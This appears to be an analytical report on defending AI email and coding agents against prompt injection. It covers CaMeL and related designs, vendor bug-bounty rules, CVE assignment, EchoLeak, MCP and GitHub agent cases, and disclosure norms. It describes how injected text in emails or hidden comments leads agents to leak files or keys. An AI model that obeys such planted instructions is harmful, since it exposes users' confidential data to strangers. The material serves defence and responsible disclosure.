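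This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, which may have been weak, and they work for a company that builds security tools on this approach. The office tasks, which are closest to the email assistant, showed no benefit because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defence. Progent still cut the share of those tasks that the agent completed from 56.3% to 28.5%.

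### CaMeL and the email assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by separating planning from reading. It develops an idea of Willison's, in which one model has tools but never reads outside text, while a second, "quarantined" model reads outside text but has no tools. With CaMeL, the employee's request for a summary of her new mail would go like this:

1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the new mail, has it summarised and displays the result.
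2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and tags them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to the quarantined model. This model reads the stranger's instruction and may well obey it, but it can only return text.
4. The interpreter stores that text without showing it to the planning model, and displays it to the employee.

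The program never calls the send-mail tool, so the file stays where it is. The stranger's email arrived too late to change the plan.

Suppose the employee instead asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The program has to search her files and send a message, and the email is supposed to influence both. The stranger who sent it could steer the search towards the merger plans. The program's structure no longer prevents the theft, so CaMeL relies on its tags. Before the message goes out, the interpreter uses them to check whether the recipient may read everything in it. If not, it can block the message or ask the employee.

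Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

That zero excludes some attacks. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent harm done purely through text, so the stranger could still make the summary false. Its developers also found two ways to leak information indirectly. In one, the attacker makes the program fail only when a secret has a certain value, and learns about the secret from whether the program fails.

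In an adaptive test of ten defences, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall. But their attacker mostly rewords injections, which makes no difference to CaMeL because it tracks where data came from. An attacker who looked for badly written rules or indirect leaks would be a harder test.

### Six ways to build a restricted agent

CaMeL is an example of one of six designs that researchers from universities and companies including IBM and Google recommend to builders in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The designs are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each design limits what the agent can do.

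| Design | How it works | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the assistant couldn't summarise an email |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside text | A stranger can alter the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get the wrong answer about itself |
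| Dual LLM | The planner never reads outside text, and the reader has no tools | The reader can write false or harmful text |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | A stranger can alter text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Injections in the remaining data |

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the second, fourth and fifth designs. They expect little loss of usefulness, because the assistant's choice of actions should seldom depend on what a stranger has written. They base this on how the designs work, not on measurements. Even so, a firm can't easily claim it had no practical alternative to an assistant that can use all its tools while reading strangers' mail.

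### Asking the employee

Several of these systems ask the user when software can't decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits an email assistant fairly well. An employee at her desk expects the assistant to send something, so she can check the recipient and the text fairly easily. Someone using the assistant by voice in a car would find that much harder.

Messages within the company need approval even though they can't carry files out, because a stranger could have the assistant write to a colleague in the employee's name, asking him to ignore a security alert. But even a careful reader can miss data hidden in a message as non-printing characters, and tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. Approvals become less reliable the more often the assistant asks for them, so a firm that requires confirmation for every action has mostly shifted the blame to the employee.

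### Checking what comes out

Ordinary software can also inspect the model's output. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared nine configurations using more than 20,000 attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages a round and built new ones from the five that had worked best.

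With no defence, the chatbot revealed everything almost immediately. The filter on incoming messages failed in round 39, and a plain rule against revealing secrets failed in round 49. Marking the user's text with tags worked until round 84. A statement that the system prompt outranked the user worked until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt worked until round 277. The failures were sudden and followed long periods in which almost nothing leaked. The last defence faced well over 2,000 attacks before it failed, so a test that stopped after a few hundred would have made it look secure.

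In tests by Deep and colleagues, only output filtering prevented every leak. The filter blocks any reply that contains pieces of the system prompt. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks over six runs, whether used alone or combined with the other defences. Without it, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, though never a secret.

The finding of zero leaks is partly due to how the test defined a leak. The filter looks for exact pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only if it found exact secrets, the chatbot's name or phrases from the prompt. A model that spelled the token backwards could have got past both. The test also used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, and the attacker was the user, not a third party. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend tools like their own.

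A filter of this kind would do little to protect the email assistant. It can recognise a token because a token is a fixed string, but a stolen merger plan can be summarised, translated or reworded. The firm can reliably check where a message is going and which file is attached, much as OpenAI's Safe Url checks transfers to third parties.

### What each layer leaves to the other

Application-level defences can rule out certain actions entirely, but none of them protects the employee from a summary that leaves out a warning or includes a made-up deadline. Only the model's own resistance to injection helps there, and when a request lets a stranger's text decide what happens next. The provider therefore still has to work on that resistance even if every builder adopts something like CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues call such requests the deepest open problem for systems that control an agent's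 actions.

Defences also make systems less useful. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, two of the filters that best resisted static attacks, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they deleted harmless content too. CaMeL caused the largest reduction on four of the five models. Progent reduced completion by at most seven points in these tests, far less than in the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues, where a small model had to write the security rules and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. These drawbacks may be small for a builder with a strong model and well-written rules, but they are greatest for a small firm with a cheap model.

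For now, the evidence favours asking both the provider and the builders to act. In the invented example of 10,000 builders, the provider should act alone only if its fix prevented more than 87.5% of losses. Going from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the number of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts by 64%, and going from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5 would cut it by 90%. These figures count attacks in a benchmark rather than losses, so they can't be compared directly with the 87.5% threshold.

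The provider view would gain support if outside testers who knew how a provider had trained its model tried thousands of new attacks through email and still almost never succeeded, because a builder's extra controls would then add little for most products. The builder view would lose support if someone showed that attackers could regularly steal files from a system like CaMeL using only actions its rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues plan to test whether such attacks can succeed. If a platform provider built the separation of planning and reading into its standard software and the share of tasks completed fell by only one or two points, it would be hard to justify leaving that work to thousands of separate firms.

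## Who must fix a reported prompt-injection flaw

Suppose a security researcher finds that a carefully worded email can make the assistant send out a confidential file. She could report this to the software firm, the platform provider or the model provider. Which of them has to act depends largely on the companies' own rules, because each company decides which reports it accepts as flaws in its products.

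### How ordinary flaws get fixed

With ordinary software, the finder of a flaw sends the vendor a private report with steps for reproducing it. The vendor reproduces the flaw, fixes the code and releases a new version. Many vendors pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to the first person to report each flaw. Once a flaw is public, it usually has a CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the catalogue and flag versions with known flaws.

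Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, including vendors, researchers and national response teams, assign CVE numbers. The organisation whose remit best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign one. This is often the product's own vendor, which then decides first whether the flaw gets a number.

Prompt injection fits this process badly. The same email may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the vendor may follow the reported steps without reproducing the attack. Every product built on a model inherits the model's weakness, so it is unclear whether a finder has discovered one flaw or hundreds. Training a model to resist one email may not stop a reworded version, so the vendor can't name a release that fixes the problem. When EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an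 attack already seen in a dozen products.

Even the cause is hard to classify. Common Weakness Enumeration is a companion list that sorts flaws by type. Its entry for prompt injection covers software that fails to neutralise outside text when it builds a prompt, but notes that indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as using third-party sources that the product should never have trusted. The email assistant can't avoid such sources because it is designed to read mail from strangers.

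### What four companies accept

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports through its existing programmes. The new programme excludes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection but pays for attacks that harm a victim. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

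OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for reporting safety problems on 25 March, alongside its existing one for security flaws. The new programme accepts reports of third-party injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

Microsoft rates an injection by its effect. If an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical when the attack needs no action from the victim and Important when the victim has to click on something. Reports of flaws with either rating can earn a reward under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot.

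Under its public rules of May 2026, Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes "model content and responses". The rules don't mention prompt injection, so anyone who finds such a flaw has to work out which category it falls into. Anthropic runs a separate programme for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques that reliably get forbidden answers from a model.

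| Company | Injection it accepts | What it excludes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or steal sensitive data | Direct injection, jailbreaks, complaints about content | Up to $20,000 |
| OpenAI | Third-party text that makes a victim's agent leak data or do harm at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, content-policy bypasses with no safety or abuse impact | No amount in the announcement |
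| Microsoft (Copilot) | Injection with a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Leaks of the system prompt, flaws in OpenAI's models, kinds of flaw that Microsoft is already addressing broadly | Up to $8,000 for manipulating the model's responses, $12,000 for disclosing information |
| Anthropic | Doesn't mention injection; requires a working demonstration | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 if the report leads to a warning in the documentation |

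Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all ask whether the attack hurts someone other than the attacker. This is a sensible test because it separates the theft of an employee's file from a user getting a chatbot to swear at him. Microsoft's rewards for reporting flaws also show how it ranks these flaws against older kinds. Reporting a Critical flaw that lets an attacker inject ordinary program code can earn $30,000.

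Under Microsoft's ratings, the email assistant's flaw would presumably be Critical if the assistant sends the file without asking anyone. If the employee first has to click to approve it, the flaw would be only Important, even though a tired employee may approve almost anything.

The companies mostly limit their programmes to their own products. Microsoft sends people who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose programme covers its own products. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft also refused to pay for flaws in agents that users had built insecurely with its tools. A researcher who broke the email assistant would therefore have to report the flaw to the software firm, which may have no reward programme and nobody who understands the report. The firm could limit the assistant's access to files, but these rules do not ensure that the model provider learns of the email that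 fooled its model.

### The 50% threshold

OpenAI's threshold excludes attacks that would be useful to a patient attacker. As in the earlier example, an email that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, uses the example of an injection that works 8% of the time, for which the chance is 81%. The post argues that a 50% rule borrowed from ordinary software excludes most real findings. Many plausibly fall below 50%, though I know of no public count.

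Judging by the system cards, these percentages are probably too high for repeated attempts on one assistant, but that is little reassurance if the attacker sends the same email to thousands of companies.

The main argument for a threshold is that staff have to confirm each report. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, they need

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

attempts, where p is the attack's success rate. That means 5 attempts at 50%, 29 at 10% and 299 at 1%. Someone who has to reset a mailbox by hand might reasonably refuse to do it 299 times, but a script could run 29 attempts cheaply. The cost of checking is a good reason to require a script from the finder and a weak one for ignoring an attack that works one time in ten.

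The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks that succeed about half the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, and one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. Ma and colleagues found that the rate also depends on how vague the victim's request is, so the same email might meet the threshold with one request and miss it with another.

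OpenAI could instead ask people who report a flaw how many times they tried the attack, how many times it succeeded and what the user had requested, then base the reward on the success rate and the harm. A 10% chance of leaking a merger plan deserves attention sooner than a 60% chance of adding an unwanted calendar entry.

### When an injection gets a CVE number

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A stranger who gets an AI assistant to send him a file has harmed confidentiality. But other parts of the program's rules, whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, make it less clear whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability.

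Getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or limiting attacks shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. Both filters and a model's training against injection seem to fit that description. On this reading, a researcher has found a vulnerability if they show that the file leaves the company, but not if they show only that a reworded email fools the model.

The rules make an exception for methods that are "fundamentally ineffective". A finder could argue that the exception applies to spotlighting, given how often Nasr and colleagues bypassed it, but a vendor could reply that spotlighting still stops unsophisticated attackers.

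The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign CVE numbers to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they may exempt a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. A vendor that warns users about an insecure default may therefore avoid a CVE number without making its product safer. The program also says that well-documented changes an authorised user makes to the defaults shouldn't count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic takes the same approach to its coding agent, Claude Code. If a user switches on a mode that accepts all edits automatically and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible.

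To decide whether a finder has found one vulnerability or several, the assigning organisation should consider whether each can be fixed independently. For example, if the same prompt injection works against twelve assistants and each builder can fix its own product, there are twelve flaws to fix.

A working group on AI has tried to give clearer guidance. Zafran, a security company, dates the group to August 2024. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from 1 October describe the group's draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, with prompt injection as one of the main subjects. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves, so its starting point for reported flaws is close to the builder view.

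### EchoLeak and a vendor that accepted the flaw

The research team Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The CVE record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft assigned the CVE number itself and published it on 11 June. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5, partly because only Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

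Aim Labs researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to "relate to privileged data", as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Microsoft treated the data leak as a flaw in Copilot, although it could have called it a known limitation of language models. Willison explains that in attacks of this kind, the model puts private data into the address of a link to the attacker's server. A product can block such links even if its model remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

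Responsibility was easy to assign in this case because Microsoft built the application and ran it on its own servers, so it could change the product for every customer at once. The CVE record lists no version number because customers had no copy of their own to update.

### The Model Context Protocol and "expected" behaviour

Anthropic, by contrast, called the behaviour that OX Security reported in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) "expected" and left it unchanged. In one of the protocol's modes, an application starts a tool by running a command on its own machine. An outsider who can change the settings that contain the command can therefore run any command there. According to OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX asked for a change several times before telling Anthropic that it would publish, and Anthropic didn't object.

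OX also sent more than 30 reports to the developers of individual products. It lists ten affected products with CVE entries. When OX published the list, three had a patch, six were marked only as reported, and one had a warning.

One of the six was Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. An injection could make it run an attacker's command without any action by the user. In that attack, the model follows instructions in outside text, the editor lets the model change the editor's settings, and the protocol runs the command it finds in those settings. OX reported the problem to Windsurf as a flaw in its product and to Anthropic as a flaw in the protocol, but OX's list shows no fix from either company.

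Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend than the word "expected" suggests, because the feature is meant to start programs and the protocol's software can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. The application's developer can at least control who edits the settings.

OX replies that Anthropic could make its software run only commands from an approved list, or only those declared in advance, and that this one change would protect every product built on it. Such lists don't always work, which weakens the argument. OX's own table includes a flaw in Upsonic, another affected product, where attackers got around a list of approved commands by passing extra instructions to a program on the list. A list in Anthropic's software might stop many attacks, but OX goes too far in claiming it would protect everyone "instantly". OX also sells tools that detect this problem, so it benefits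 from the attention.

As long as Anthropic considers the behaviour intended, the CVE numbers go to the downstream developers. This follows the rule about independent fixes, because each developer can fix its own product. It also means that users of each of the six products must wait for that product's developer to fix it.

### Three coding agents on GitHub

Security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found that one prompt-injection method worked against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports. All three agents ran on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on stored code. Guan put instructions in the titles of proposed changes or in comments. The agents read these as part of their work and revealed passwords and access keys.

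In the Anthropic and Google cases, the flaw involved several organisations. Anthropic or Google supplied the model and the agent, GitHub supplied the platform, and the code's owner supplied the secrets. Microsoft owns GitHub, so for GitHub's own agent, the agent and the platform came from the same corporate group.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes what each company did. Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal GitHub access tokens, and he confirmed it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation. Anthropic's May 2026 rules also set a $100 payment for reports that lead to such warnings.

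GitHub first called the problem a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but paid $500 in March. According to Guan's account, reproduced by ThreatCluster, Google paid $1,337. He also writes that he got past all three protections GitHub had added around its agent: environment filtering, secret scanning and network restrictions.

The Next Web reports that none of the three companies published a security notice or assigned a CVE number. Guan complains that people using older versions of these tools may never learn about the risk, because their scanners have nothing to look for.

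Even without a safe version to offer, a notice could have told the owners of the code to keep valuable keys away from these agents. The companies could answer that a CVE number helps most when users can move to a safe version, and that if every version can be fooled, the scanner would raise a permanent alarm, which people soon ignore. That answer is especially awkward for Microsoft, because it published a number for EchoLeak in Copilot, which required no action from customers, while its subsidiary published none for an agent whose users could have reduced their own risk.

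The owners had some responsibility too. In at least one common set-up, GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from changes proposed through outside copies of the code, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. An owner who chose a less restrictive set-up made the theft easier. Whether that excuses the agent's vendor depends on how clearly the vendor explained the danger beforehand.

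### The case for a narrow scope

The companies first argue that they can't patch a model's general tendency to obey. They can only train the model to obey less often, and a report about one conversation is of limited use for that. Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button, because it records the model version and the user's context, which the training teams need. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

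They also fear that the reports would never end. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company excluded jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own session, and partly because it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same. The programme pays only the first reporter, so if it couldn't recognise duplicates, anyone could reword a known attack and claim a reward.

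The people who process reports already have too much to do. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, participants described sharply rising workloads, duplicates and false findings, and many thought the current demands would be difficult to sustain. They were discussing all kinds of flaws found using AI, so this isn't evidence of a large increase in injection reports, but the same staff would often have to read those.

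Finders can reply that a company can fix the product without fixing the model, and EchoLeak is their best example. The possible wordings of an attack may be endless, but a product has a limited number of ways to send data out or change something. If companies grouped reports by the route an attack takes, a hundred rewordings of the same email would count as one flaw, and the first person to report the route would get the reward. Anthropic's rule of one payment for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause could work this way, unless the company defines the underlying cause as the model's inability to recognise outside instructions, which would make every injection a duplicate of the first.

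The companies' remaining argument is that the user approved the action or chose the risky setting. This is fair when the user knew what would happen. In Guan's attack on GitHub's agent, however, the instructions were in a comment that the web page didn't display. The developer who assigned the task to the agent saw an ordinary request, so starting the agent can't count as approving the theft.

Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain a useful middle category, the "abuse risk". A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a feature that should stay available, so the company has to protect the feature against large-scale misuse. Google has since moved AI-related cases to its new programme, but the category suits an assistant that reads mail from strangers. The software firm would have a continuing duty to reduce the damage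 and couldn't close a report merely because no complete fix exists.

### What would settle these disputes

Finders and vendors need an agreed test for when an injection counts as a flaw in a product. The rules and cases above suggest four questions:

1. Did the instruction come from someone whose orders the product had no reason to follow?
2. Did it lead to a disclosure or action that this person had no right to bring about?
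3. Could the product's vendor block or narrow that route, even if the model remained just as easy to fool?
4. Did the user fail to see and approve the actual result?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the vendor should accept the flaw as its own and fix it. EchoLeak clearly meets this test, and so does the theft by email in the running example, because the firm could make the assistant ask before sending files outside the company. A jailbreak in the attacker's own session fails the second question. A hidden instruction that only makes a summary false would usually fail the third, because the firm can do little about it. That report should go to the model provider for use in training.

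The test doesn't need a minimum success rate for the attack. The rate would affect how urgently the vendor acts and how much it pays, and a vendor could still insist on seeing the attack work.

For MCP, the argument depends on the third question, which an experiment could help to answer. Someone could add OX's proposed restrictions to Anthropic's software, run it with the more than 200 open-source projects that OX says are affected, and count how many legitimate tools stop working and how many attacks still succeed. If few tools broke and most attacks failed, Anthropic would find it hard to keep calling the behaviour expected. If attackers regularly got through by using approved programs, as they did with Upsonic, individual developers would still have to do most of the work of preventing attacks.

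Someone also has to apply the test when the vendor and the finder disagree. In October 2025 the CVE Board discussed whether a group with several perspectives should make the final decision on disputed records, or whether each record should present both sides. A record presenting both sides would have been enough to warn users of the three coding agents, but someone would have had to create it.

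## What researchers owe when they publish attacks and defences

The software firm will probably learn about defences from published research. If a paper reports that a filter stops 99% of injections, the firm may install the filter and leave the assistant's send-mail tool on. If the researchers tested the filter only against old attacks, the firm has taken a risk it didn't know about. Builders act on what researchers publish, even though researchers neither train the model nor sell the product.

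Researchers who break defences want anyone who proposes a defence to make a serious attempt to break it first. Specialists in vulnerability disclosure want people who find flaws to warn the affected companies before publishing. Researchers may also have a duty to turn defences into something developers can use, though that work may instead be the responsibility of the companies that profit from AI.

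### How honest testing became a norm

The norm comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Attackers usually make them by following the model's gradient, which measures how each small change to the image affects the model's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but attackers could no longer find them by following the gradient in the standard way.

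Getting past such a defence could be simple. Suppose it first cleans up an image x with a step g that has no usable gradient, then classifies the result with f. Cleaning changes the image very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the gradient of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

With this and other methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. In four cases, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The attacks stayed within the limits that each paper had set on the attacker, so they were a fair test of the defences.

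Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such lessons into rules for testing. They want researchers to define the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. For an image classifier, they give this measure of the damage an attacker can do:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum covers every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

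Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and x′ is an altered version. D measures how much the image has changed, ε is the largest change allowed, and L measures the model's error. For each image, the attacker picks the allowed alteration that causes the most error, and E averages those errors across images. Random testing is a poor way to find these worst cases, which an attacker looks for on purpose. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

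The worst case is even harder to find for prompt injection, because an attacker can write anything in an email, with no natural limit (ε) on how much the input can change. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of only 50 tokens. Testing can therefore reveal attacks that defeat a defence, but it can't prove that none exist.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) repeated the exercise with thirteen more defences. It argues that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation behind it, but doesn't dismiss the underlying techniques as worthless. Athalye and colleagues had listed typical signs of a useless gradient, and some researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned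 that passing such a checklist doesn't prove a defence is sound.

Many researchers dropped these habits when they turned to language models. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, consider adaptive testing for language models "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. Most papers reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

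Some newer work does better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. A builder who saw only the first figure would have underestimated the risk by about half.

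### What a sound test involves

Suppose someone proposes a new filter for the email assistant. Taken together, the recommendations of these researchers amount to the following steps:

1. State what the attacker wants and what he can do. For example, he wants a confidential file and can send any number of emails, but can't change the assistant's settings.
2. Assume that he has read the paper. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A random key drawn afresh for each email might qualify, but a fixed hidden prompt printed in the paper doesn't.
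3. Run the known attacks, as a bare minimum.
4. Work out why those attacks fail and write new ones aimed at that mechanism. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defence by hand, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.
5. Check the successful attacks by hand, since an automated grader is also a model that text can fool.
6. Measure how well the assistant does its ordinary work with the filter on. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, treat lost usefulness as one of the two things every evaluation must measure.
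7. Release the code, and report how many attempts the testers made and which kinds of attack they left out.

Prompt injection benchmarks can omit many kinds of attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify injections by nine properties, such as whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the text and whether the attack waits for a condition. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and even with all nine pooled, 13% of the possible pairings between categories never occur. When they generated variants of 40 office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, they found some successful attacks that the original cases had missed.

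One of their examples applies to the email assistant. A defence may limit what a stranger's email can make the assistant do today, but the email could also plant a rule in the assistant's long-term memory, which the assistant may treat as trusted guidance in a later session. The defence still works as designed, but a general claim that it stops prompt injection would mislead the firm.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that testing defences outside the model requires a different kind of attack, one that causes harm through actions the rules permit.

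The main objection to all this is the resources it requires. According to Nasr and colleagues, one standard automated attack takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to optimise 20 tokens of text. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this objection with a method for auditing a defence with existing attacks, so its developers needn't invent a new one. The method raised attack success rates against leading defences from near zero to as much as 96%.

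A team that can't afford even this can say so and publish an incomplete test, as long as it doesn't base a broad claim on it. Narisetty and colleagues, for example, called their own result one small data point.

Researchers who attack defences also have a duty to be fair. Carlini and colleagues require them to stay within the limits that the defence's designers stated. If the designers promised protection only against attacks in strangers' emails, someone who tampers with the system prompt may learn something useful but hasn't broken the defence.

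### Whom to tell about a shared flaw

Suppose a researcher finds an email that fools the firm's assistant and eleven competing products, which run on four different models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Four of the twelve belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about those companies' own AI systems. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The researcher would have to contact each company herself, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no reporting channel at 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%).

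*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, had already drawn attention to this fragmented reporting. It informed *FLARE-AI*'s broad definition of a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition has no minimum success rate, so an injection that works one time in ten would count as a flaw, though it would not qualify for OpenAI's reward programme.

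*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that send reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its Llama models.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI. Someone who finds a flaw answers at least six questions, then downloads the report or sends it to recipients of their choice. If they tag a model, the software adds its developer and the relevant security agencies and incident databases to the list of recipients. In the email example, the model provider would receive the report along with the software firm, whereas company reward programmes don't ensure that both receive it.

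The team developed FLARE-AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, the coordination centre CERT and others, and several partners have committed to connecting to it. The public version is an early demonstration, and the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI stores no reports itself, but the recipients presumably do, and sending reports to more recipients gives more people the chance to leak an attack before anyone has reduced the danger.

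### How long to wait

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. The Zero Day Initiative, which handles reports about ordinary software, allows vendors 120 days. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

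AI companies given the same deadline to deal with a flaw have responded differently. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from a by-product of a system's operation, such as its timing. The researchers told 28 model providers about it in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and several never answered. Five months was enough for the companies that wanted to act, and waiting longer might have achieved little with the rest.

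That flaw had a fix, but a researcher who waited for a complete fix to prompt injection might never publish. A more sensible deadline gives the vendor time to block the specific attack path in its product, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model, so *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* asks researchers only to do their best to alert the model's provider or the platforms that host it.

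Researchers who find a new way to attack a particular product should notify its vendor, even if the technique is already public. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the vendors no advance notice because its methods were widely known and it had found no new technical flaw. That is reasonable for a general tendency of language models, but it would have been a bad rule for EchoLeak, where the report of an old technique still led Microsoft to close a hole in Copilot.

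### Whether publication arms attackers

The case for secrecy is stronger for prompt injection than for ordinary flaws. A published attack on ordinary software stops working on machines that have installed the vendor's patch, but a published injection may keep working on some products indefinitely, and a criminal with no technical skill can paste it into 10,000 emails. Attackers are already active. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure shows whether the attackers learned from published research.

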